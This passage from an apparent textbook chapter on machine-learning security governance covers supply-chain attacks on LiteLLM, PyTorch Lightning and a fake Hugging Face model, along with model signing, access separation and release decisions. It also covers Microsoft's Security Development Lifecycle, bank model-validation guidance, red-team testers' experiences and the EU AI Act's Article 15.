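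### Compromised packages and downloaded models

Machine-learning software depends on packages, which are code that other people have written and published. One package, LiteLLM, lets a program use language models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026, someone published two versions that collected passwords and keys from the user's machine and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, blocked them.

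*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded over 95 million times a month. If spread evenly, that would be about 88,000 downloads in any 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older versions or repeat downloads by automated systems, so this is only a rough guide to how many machines were at risk.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the malicious releases followed the exposure of a credential through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. LiteLLM replaced its credentials and moved to a new release process with isolated environments. Users who had installed either version had to replace every credential on the machine, because deleting the package could not recover the data it had already sent.

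PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, had a similar problem on 30 April 2026. In a notice that appears in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), the maintainers said that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that seemed designed to steal credentials. They told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace their credentials and rebuild affected machines. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the releases to a takeover of the publisher's account.

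Downloaded models can also bring in malware. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described malware in a fake copy of an OpenAI model. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because HiddenLayer considers the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that looked computer-generated. Hugging Face removed the page.

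Users who followed the instructions on that page ran a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords from Windows machines. Because the malware came through the script and not the model's weights, storing the weights as safetensors would not have protected anyone who ran the script. A company that allows only safe model formats still has to check the code that comes with each model.

### What does a signature prove?

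A digital signature lets a computer check that a file is the one that a particular person or system approved. At the bank, it could work like this:

1. The release system calculates a digest of the model file, which is a short string of characters. Changing even one weight produces a different digest.
2. It uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to turn the digest into a signature.
3. It saves the model and the signature in the registry. The bank stores the matching public key somewhere that the registry's users cannot change.
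4. Before loading the model, the live service calculates the digest again and uses the public key to check it against the signature.
5. If they don't match, the service refuses to load the file.

If a model consists of several files, the system can sign a list of their digests. It has to verify the signature before loading the model, because a malicious pickle file runs its code while it loads.

An attacker who can replace the public key can sign files with his own key, and those files will pass the signature check, so it matters where users get the public key. LiteLLM now signs its container images, which package the software with everything it needs to run. It recommends taking the public key from a specific version of its code that nobody can alter later.

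A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. The live service would therefore have rejected a detector that an intruder had overwritten through the MLflow flaw. But a signature doesn't prove that the model is accurate, can resist attacks or was trained on clean data. If the bank's pipeline trained a detector on poisoned payments and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

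A signature also doesn't prove that the signer is honest. Whoever made the fake OpenAI page could have signed its files, and the signature would have matched. Users would have been safe only if they had checked that the key belonged to OpenAI.

Signing also fails to protect users if an attacker steals the signing key. LiteLLM's early evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed the official release process and uploaded the two malicious versions directly to PyPI. If that process had signed every package and users had checked the signatures, they would have rejected both versions, unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key.

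Signing places little burden on data scientists if the bank requires it only for models in live use, because they can still load unsigned models in experiments. Nightly retraining is harder because a system has to sign the new model with no one present. The bank should keep the signing key in a separate service that signs only models that have passed the release gate. An intruder in the pipeline could then get a model signed only if it passed the gate.

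### Inventories, isolation and narrower access

An inventory lists everything a model depends on, including its training data, any earlier model it was built from, and the exact version of each package. It should also record where the model and its supporting software run. When the LiteLLM news broke, a company might not have known that it used the package, because other packages can install it automatically. LiteLLM published programs that search build records for the two bad versions. A company with a complete inventory could have looked up whether it used either version.

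Ray is also easy to overlook. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* points out that Ray is often installed as a Python package rather than as an ordinary business application, so a search has to cover developers' machines, containers and cloud systems. Software can compile most of an inventory automatically, but it will miss packages that data scientists install on unregistered machines.

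Many teams also "pin" their packages, which means they install only the exact versions they have chosen. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the attack because it used pinned packages. However, pinning can keep a company on a version with a known flaw. Attackers were exploiting MLflow within hours, and a company pinned to an older version would have stayed exposed until someone updated the pin. Pinning therefore works best when someone has the authority to approve an urgent update the same day.

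An isolated training environment, with no open internet connection and only the credentials the job needs, would have disrupted several of the attacks. The malicious LiteLLM versions had to send stolen credentials to an outside server, the fake OpenAI model's script had to download the rest of its malware, and the people who took over Ray servers had to fetch their mining software. Isolation would have done less against the MLflow attack, because the server itself returned the credentials to the attacker.

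Isolation probably hinders data scientists more than any of the other measures. To try a new package, they have to wait for the security team to copy it into an internal collection. If that takes two weeks, people will be tempted to train models on their own laptops, where the protection does not apply. The bank could let data scientists experiment freely with invented payments and require isolation only for jobs that use real ones. It could also measure how quickly the security team approves packages, so that someone is held responsible for delays.

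Narrower access means that no single account can carry a change all the way from the data to the live detector. The bank might divide its pipeline like this:

| Account | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add new payments | Change old payments or the test set |
| Training | Read training payments and save a candidate model | Approve or release a model |
| Testing | Test a candidate and record the results | Change the candidate |
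| Release | Put a signed model into use | Read customers' payments |

An intruder with the training account could still steal payment records or build a bad model, but could not deploy it directly. But a data scientist who finds a fault on a Saturday night also can't fix the live detector alone. The bank needs an emergency procedure, or people will start sharing passwords.

### Is one platform safer than many notebooks?

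Without a shared platform, data scientists usually work in separate notebooks, which are documents for writing and running code, often on their own machines. Zhang and colleagues argue in their SecMLOps paper that central control of models improves oversight. Central control also gives the security team one system to update and one set of logs to read.

Suppose the bank has 20 data scientists, each with a separate notebook that has a 5% chance of a break-in each year. If a break-in costs L, the expected annual cost is 20 × 0.05 × L, or L. A break-in to a platform that holds all the same material would cost 20L, so if the annual chance of one is Q, the expected cost is 20QL. The platform is therefore cheaper on average if Q is below 5%, meaning it is harder to break into than a single notebook, although one break-in would still cost 20 times as much.

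That calculation assumes that each notebook holds different data. If all 20 hold copies of the same payment records, a single break-in could leak them. If break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To protect those records, the bank should prefer the platform unless it expects the platform's chance of a break-in to exceed 64% a year.

The attacks on MLflow and Ray are the best evidence that a shared platform creates new risks, because attackers look for popular platforms and act quickly when they find a flaw. But the attacks are limited as evidence against central control, because individual teams may have set up many of the exposed Ray servers without the security staff's knowledge. A managed platform is supposed to replace that kind of scattered tooling.

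A shared platform seems the better choice if the bank requires passwords, installs urgent updates quickly and divides access. Without those precautions, it could be worse than the old notebooks, since a single mistake would expose everything. The bank also has to delete the payment records from the notebooks after the move, or attackers will have a new target in addition to the old ones.

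## Who should decide whether a model is released?

A shared platform can block the deployment of a model that lacks the required signatures, but the company has to decide whose signatures to require. It could leave the decision to the data science team, give the security team a veto, require both teams to approve, or have a senior executive accept the risk in writing. For a model that attackers can reach, the executive is probably the best choice, as long as she is accountable for the harm from delays as well as attacks and hears directly from the people who tested the model.

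In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) assign the defense of each point of attack to a profession. They give communication channels to network and IT security staff, sensors to operations staff and the model's structure to data scientists, and they want all these people to work together. This would help in companies where protecting models is nobody's job, but it doesn't settle who decides on a release when the security staff want another month of tests and the data scientists want to launch on Monday.

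### Who pays for a mistake?

A company can release a model that it should have held back, or hold back a model that it should have released. At the invented bank, a wrong release might put a detector into use that dishonest shops can fool. A wrong delay would keep the old detector running, although the new one catches more fraud. The costs fall on different people depending on who decides:

| Who decides | Who pays for a wrong release | Who pays for a wrong delay |
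|---|---|---|
| Data science team | Mostly the security team, the fraud investigators and customers | The data science team, which misses its target, and customers |
| Security team, through a veto | The security team, which takes the blame, and customers | Mostly the data science team, the card business and customers |
| Both teams together | Both teams, though each can blame the other, and customers | Mostly the data science team, the card business and customers |
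| An executive | The executive who signed, and customers | The same executive, through lower profits, and customers |

A little algebra shows why this matters. Let q be the chance that the new model has a weakness that attackers will exploit, L the loss if they do, and D the cost of a delay long enough to find and fix it. The bank as a whole gains by waiting when qL is greater than D, or

q > D / L.

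If the loss would be £1 million and the delay would cost £50,000, the bank should wait whenever q is above 5%. But a team is likely to give more weight to the costs it will have to answer for. If it feels a share a of the loss and a share b of the cost of delay, it will want to wait only when

q > (b / a) · (D / L).

Suppose the data science team is responsible for the whole delay but only a tenth of the loss, so its threshold is 50%. If the security team is responsible for the whole loss but only a tenth of the delay, its threshold is 0.5%. The two teams could then agree that q is 3% and still disagree about the release. The data scientists would be right to go ahead at 3%, but the security team would be right to wait if q were 20%.

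If both teams must approve a release, as the secure MLOps framework requires, the model goes live only if q is below both of these thresholds. For a new feature, the result is the same as a security veto. Joint approval differs from a security veto when the security team proposes the change. If it proposes a detector that resists evasion but catches slightly less ordinary fraud, the data scientists can block it, and the existing detector, which is easier to evade, stays in use.

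An executive who answers for both fraud losses and the profits of the card business weighs the two costs about equally, so her threshold should be close to the bank's 5%. But she doesn't know q and has to get it from the two teams, each of which has a reason to bias its estimate.

### Microsoft's two-month halt

In 2002, Microsoft's leaders chose to delay new development for the sake of security. Bill Gates, then chairman, had told the company's 50,000 employees to put security ahead of features, according to CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report*. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reports that 8,500 engineers stopped writing new code to review what they already had. Managers planned for a month, but the review took nearly two. Microsoft spent more than $100 million on security in that half-year, most of it on the halt.

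A security team probably could not impose a delay of that size by veto. Lipner and Howard (2005), who worked in Microsoft's security group, write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the reviews would have been much more difficult without active support from top management.

The company turned this emergency effort into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle, which it launched in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. As Lipner and Howard describe it, each product team gets an adviser from a central security team at the start of a project. The product team then works out who might attack the software and how, and tests the code with that in mind. Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review to assess whether it is secure enough for customers.

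This compulsory review shows the product team and top management how well the software is likely to withstand attack. Lipner and Howard call it "not simply a pass/fail exercise". If the reviewers find many similar flaws, the product team has to deal with the cause, for instance by improving its training or tools. Lipner and Howard do not explain who decides if the product team rejects the reviewers' opinion. The arrangement they describe is closest to the executive model, with the security team supplying an independent estimate of q.

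In an interview that Microsoft published, Howard said that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 had in its first year. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a similar comparison, with 24 security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 and 62 for Windows 2000. Over the first two and a half years after each release, Microsoft counted 49 vulnerabilities in Windows Server 2003 and 84 in Windows 2000, a 42% reduction.

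The new process probably helped, but these figures can't show how much. Microsoft didn't develop a similar product the old way at the same time for comparison. It also changed several things at once, including training, code reviews, testing tools and default settings. Windows Server 2003 left many little-used features off by default, which reduces the harm from flaws in them even if nobody fixes those flaws. The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard outsiders look for them, and the two products came out about three years apart.

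The timing of the halt also complicates the claim. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) points out that it came two years into the development of Windows Server 2003, so engineers were reviewing code they had written before security became a priority. Any improvement in that product therefore came more from fixing existing code than from designing it securely from the start. Microsoft's bulletins for all its products also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004, by eWeek's count. The same campaign may explain part of that fall, but nobody can separate its effect from other causes.

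Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to make conclusive claims. Their results also concern software flaws, and fixing those rarely makes a program worse at its job, whereas making a model robust can make the model worse at its job.

### Independent checks in banks

Banks have more experience than most companies in separating the people who build models from the people who check them. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) advised US banks that models should generally be validated by staff who had not developed them, did not use them and had no stake in whether they passed. Developers could do some of the checking if an independent person then reviewed their work critically.

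On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with a looser version. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank's models should still face "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. But the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could therefore put its validators in the same department as its developers if it could show that their reviews were good.

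The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance would cover the invented bank's fraud detector if the bank were American and large enough, but not the complaints agent, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about such systems.

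A good argument for the looser rule is that a validator in a distant department may be independent but not understand the model, like the bank security team that had never worked on a project with the data scientists. The argument against it is that managers can check an organisation chart more easily than they can judge how rigorous a review is. If the head of data science decides the validators' pay, a bank will find it hard to tell whether a favourable report came from a rigorous review or was written to protect that pay. The agencies recognise this danger and list conflicting incentives between developers and validators among the things a bank should manage.

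Both versions are based on supervisors' experience and give no figures for how many bad models independent validation has stopped. Ordinary validation relies partly on comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. That comparison would not reveal the gift-card gap until thieves had used it, so the validators would also need the security team's attacks.

The 2026 guidance is most useful on urgent releases. It allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If a new kind of fraud spread over a weekend, the hypothetical bank could release an updated detector on Saturday for the affected shops only and finish testing it on Monday, whereas a strict veto would leave customers exposed for two more days.

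### When testers find something unwelcome

Executives can consider an attack in their decision only if they hear about it, and managers sometimes don't want them to. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems to find their weaknesses, or did closely related work. One tester had examined a weather-forecasting system for a client. When his team made it produce fake disaster warnings, the leaders were amused and thought of using the results for publicity. Then the testers got into the system behind the forecasts and paused its sensors, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The leaders were furious and told the testers to stop.

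Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. An engineer at an online shop said her company did not want to be the least compliant with safety rules but would aim to be "the second least", since the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

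These interviews show how organisations can sideline findings, but not how often they do. Five of the participants were university researchers, more than half had less than a year's experience, and the study gives the testers' side of each dispute. Most participants were looking for harmful or misleading text and pictures, which is a different task from evading a fraud detector. Still, an unwelcome finding about a fraud detector would threaten a launch date in much the same way.

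A veto would not have been enough to protect the weather testers, because their leaders could end the test before it produced a reason to refuse the release. The testers lacked the right to finish the test and report the result to someone outside the project. Similarly, a veto gives a company's security team little power if the product director decides what the team may test.

Late testing made things worse. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before the public release. By then, correcting a basic flaw meant redoing months of work. In the formula, late testing raises D. If the bank could deal with false account ages for £5,000 at the design stage, the change would be worth making whenever q was above 0.5%. If the same change cost £50,000 just before launch, even a perfectly fair executive would accept any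 q up to 5%. Some of the anger that testers meet may therefore come from the timing of the test rather than hostility to security.

### Should testers work inside product teams?

Ren and colleagues want testing to take place throughout development, so that testers can raise problems while they are still easy to fix. That would mean working closely with the developers, and one interview participant warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, make the same mistakes and become less creative. A manager told another participant's team to avoid any attack already described online, on the grounds that the engineers would have fixed it, though nobody seems to have checked.

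A tester who works closely with the data scientists can lose independence in two ways. After a year with them, he may come to share their assumptions, which bringing in a tester from outside the team solves. If the data scientists also control his promotion, he may see a fault clearly and keep quiet. Giving that control to a manager outside the product team removes that pressure.

Hiring outside testers does not automatically solve either problem. The tester whose boss hinted that the defenders should win worked for an outside firm, and so did the tester whose leaders stopped the weather exercise. Outside testers want the next contract, much as employees want a promotion. An outside firm would be more independent if the bank's audit department, rather than the team whose model was being tested, chose and paid it.

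Microsoft's lifecycle tried to combine close involvement with independence. An adviser from the central security team worked with a product team from the beginning, and the central team also carried out the final review. Lipner and Howard say a successful attack at that stage means earlier work has failed. In their experience, attacking finished software is a poor way to find most flaws, and working out the likely threats during design is the most valuable part of the process. However, the central team could end up judging its own adviser's work. The bank could reduce this risk by asking someone who had never worked on the detector to run the last round of attacks.

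Embedding testers in the data science team makes them somewhat less independent, but this is probably worth it for most models, because an independent tester who arrives in the last week can only delay or block the launch.

### Two AI companies in 2026

Two developers of large AI models have recently described such decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused internal work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, where that work did not meet new security requirements. It began releasing Astra to selected customers in September. Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

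Both decisions mainly concerned a powerful model's dangerous capabilities and whether the company could keep it under control. Adversarial robustness, such as whether someone could trick a model into misclassifying a payment, was a lesser concern. The accounts of these decisions come from the companies themselves and give outsiders little means of judging whether the measures were sufficient.

They are still useful examples of who can make such a choice. A security team can ask for 150 engineers, but only someone with authority over the products can take them off other work and accept the delay to new features. OpenAI's pause also applied before release, which makes sense when a model could do harm inside the company. It would make sense for the bank too if a test version of the complaints agent had access to real accounts.

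### What the bank could put in writing

At the invented bank, the head of card payments should decide, since she answers for both fraud and profits. The head of data science or security would apply their own team's threshold. The payments head doesn't need to see every model, because the data science team can release routine updates within agreed limits. At the supermarket chain, the data science team could decide alone about the milk forecast, since outsiders can't reach it.

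For anything more exposed, the security team could have the right to stop a release for ten working days. It would have to describe the attack it feared and what evidence would satisfy it, while the data scientists would have to estimate the cost of waiting. If the teams still disagreed after that, the head of card payments would decide. Her acceptance of the account-age field might read like this:

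| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Recall rises from 80% to 86% if shops report honestly |
| Known weakness | Recall may fall to 50% on frauds with a false account age |
| Limits | Only 50 shops, whose records the bank has checked |
| Monitoring | Investigators check account ages in 100 frauds |
| Reason to switch it off | More than six of the 100 involve a false age |
| Objections | The security team wanted a longer trial with ten shops |
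| Expiry | Three months after release |

The limit of six comes from the earlier break-even share of one fraud in 16. Writing the limit down before the release also prevents a later argument about whether seven is acceptable.

The best objection to this arrangement is that a busy executive will sign whatever she gets. The expiry date helps because the release lapses unless she looks at it again. The record of objections also helps because she can't later claim that nobody warned her. The bank's internal auditors could compare old acceptances with what happened afterwards. For example, if she had overruled the security team 20 times in a year, they could check how many of the feared attacks took place. A low number might mean that the security team was too cautious or that nobody had noticed the attacks, so the auditors would also have to check how the bank looked for them.

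During a suspected attack, the security team should be able to restore the previous detector without waiting for approval and explain the decision afterwards. If the team is wrong about the attack, the bank will have used a weaker fraud detector for a few hours.

### Risks to people outside the company

An executive can accept the risk of lost profits on the company's behalf, but not the risk of injury to a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect. The pedestrian has not agreed to that risk and gains nothing from an early launch. This is the best reason to have some requirements that nobody in the company can waive.

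The EU AI Act's *Article 15* will require AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lives. According to the European Commission's official summary and text of the article, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system should also cope with errors and faults, and its security measures should deal with threats such as poisoning and evasion.

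The article therefore covers the concerns of both teams. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output that an attacker causes from those with natural causes, such as drift. A company will have to deal with both, and it could not use a model's accuracy to excuse weak security, or vice versa.

These duties have not yet taken effect, because the European Union postponed them in a regulation that, as Cooley reports, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who gets a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The invented bank's detector would probably be exempt, because Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

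Even when it applies, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will leave much to the company's judgement. It sets no minimum for robust accuracy, requires measures against poisoning and evasion only "where appropriate", and doesn't name the team or executive who must approve a release. Whoever approves a high-risk model must be able to explain to a regulator why its accuracy and defences were good enough, and why the company did not give up a little more of one for the other.
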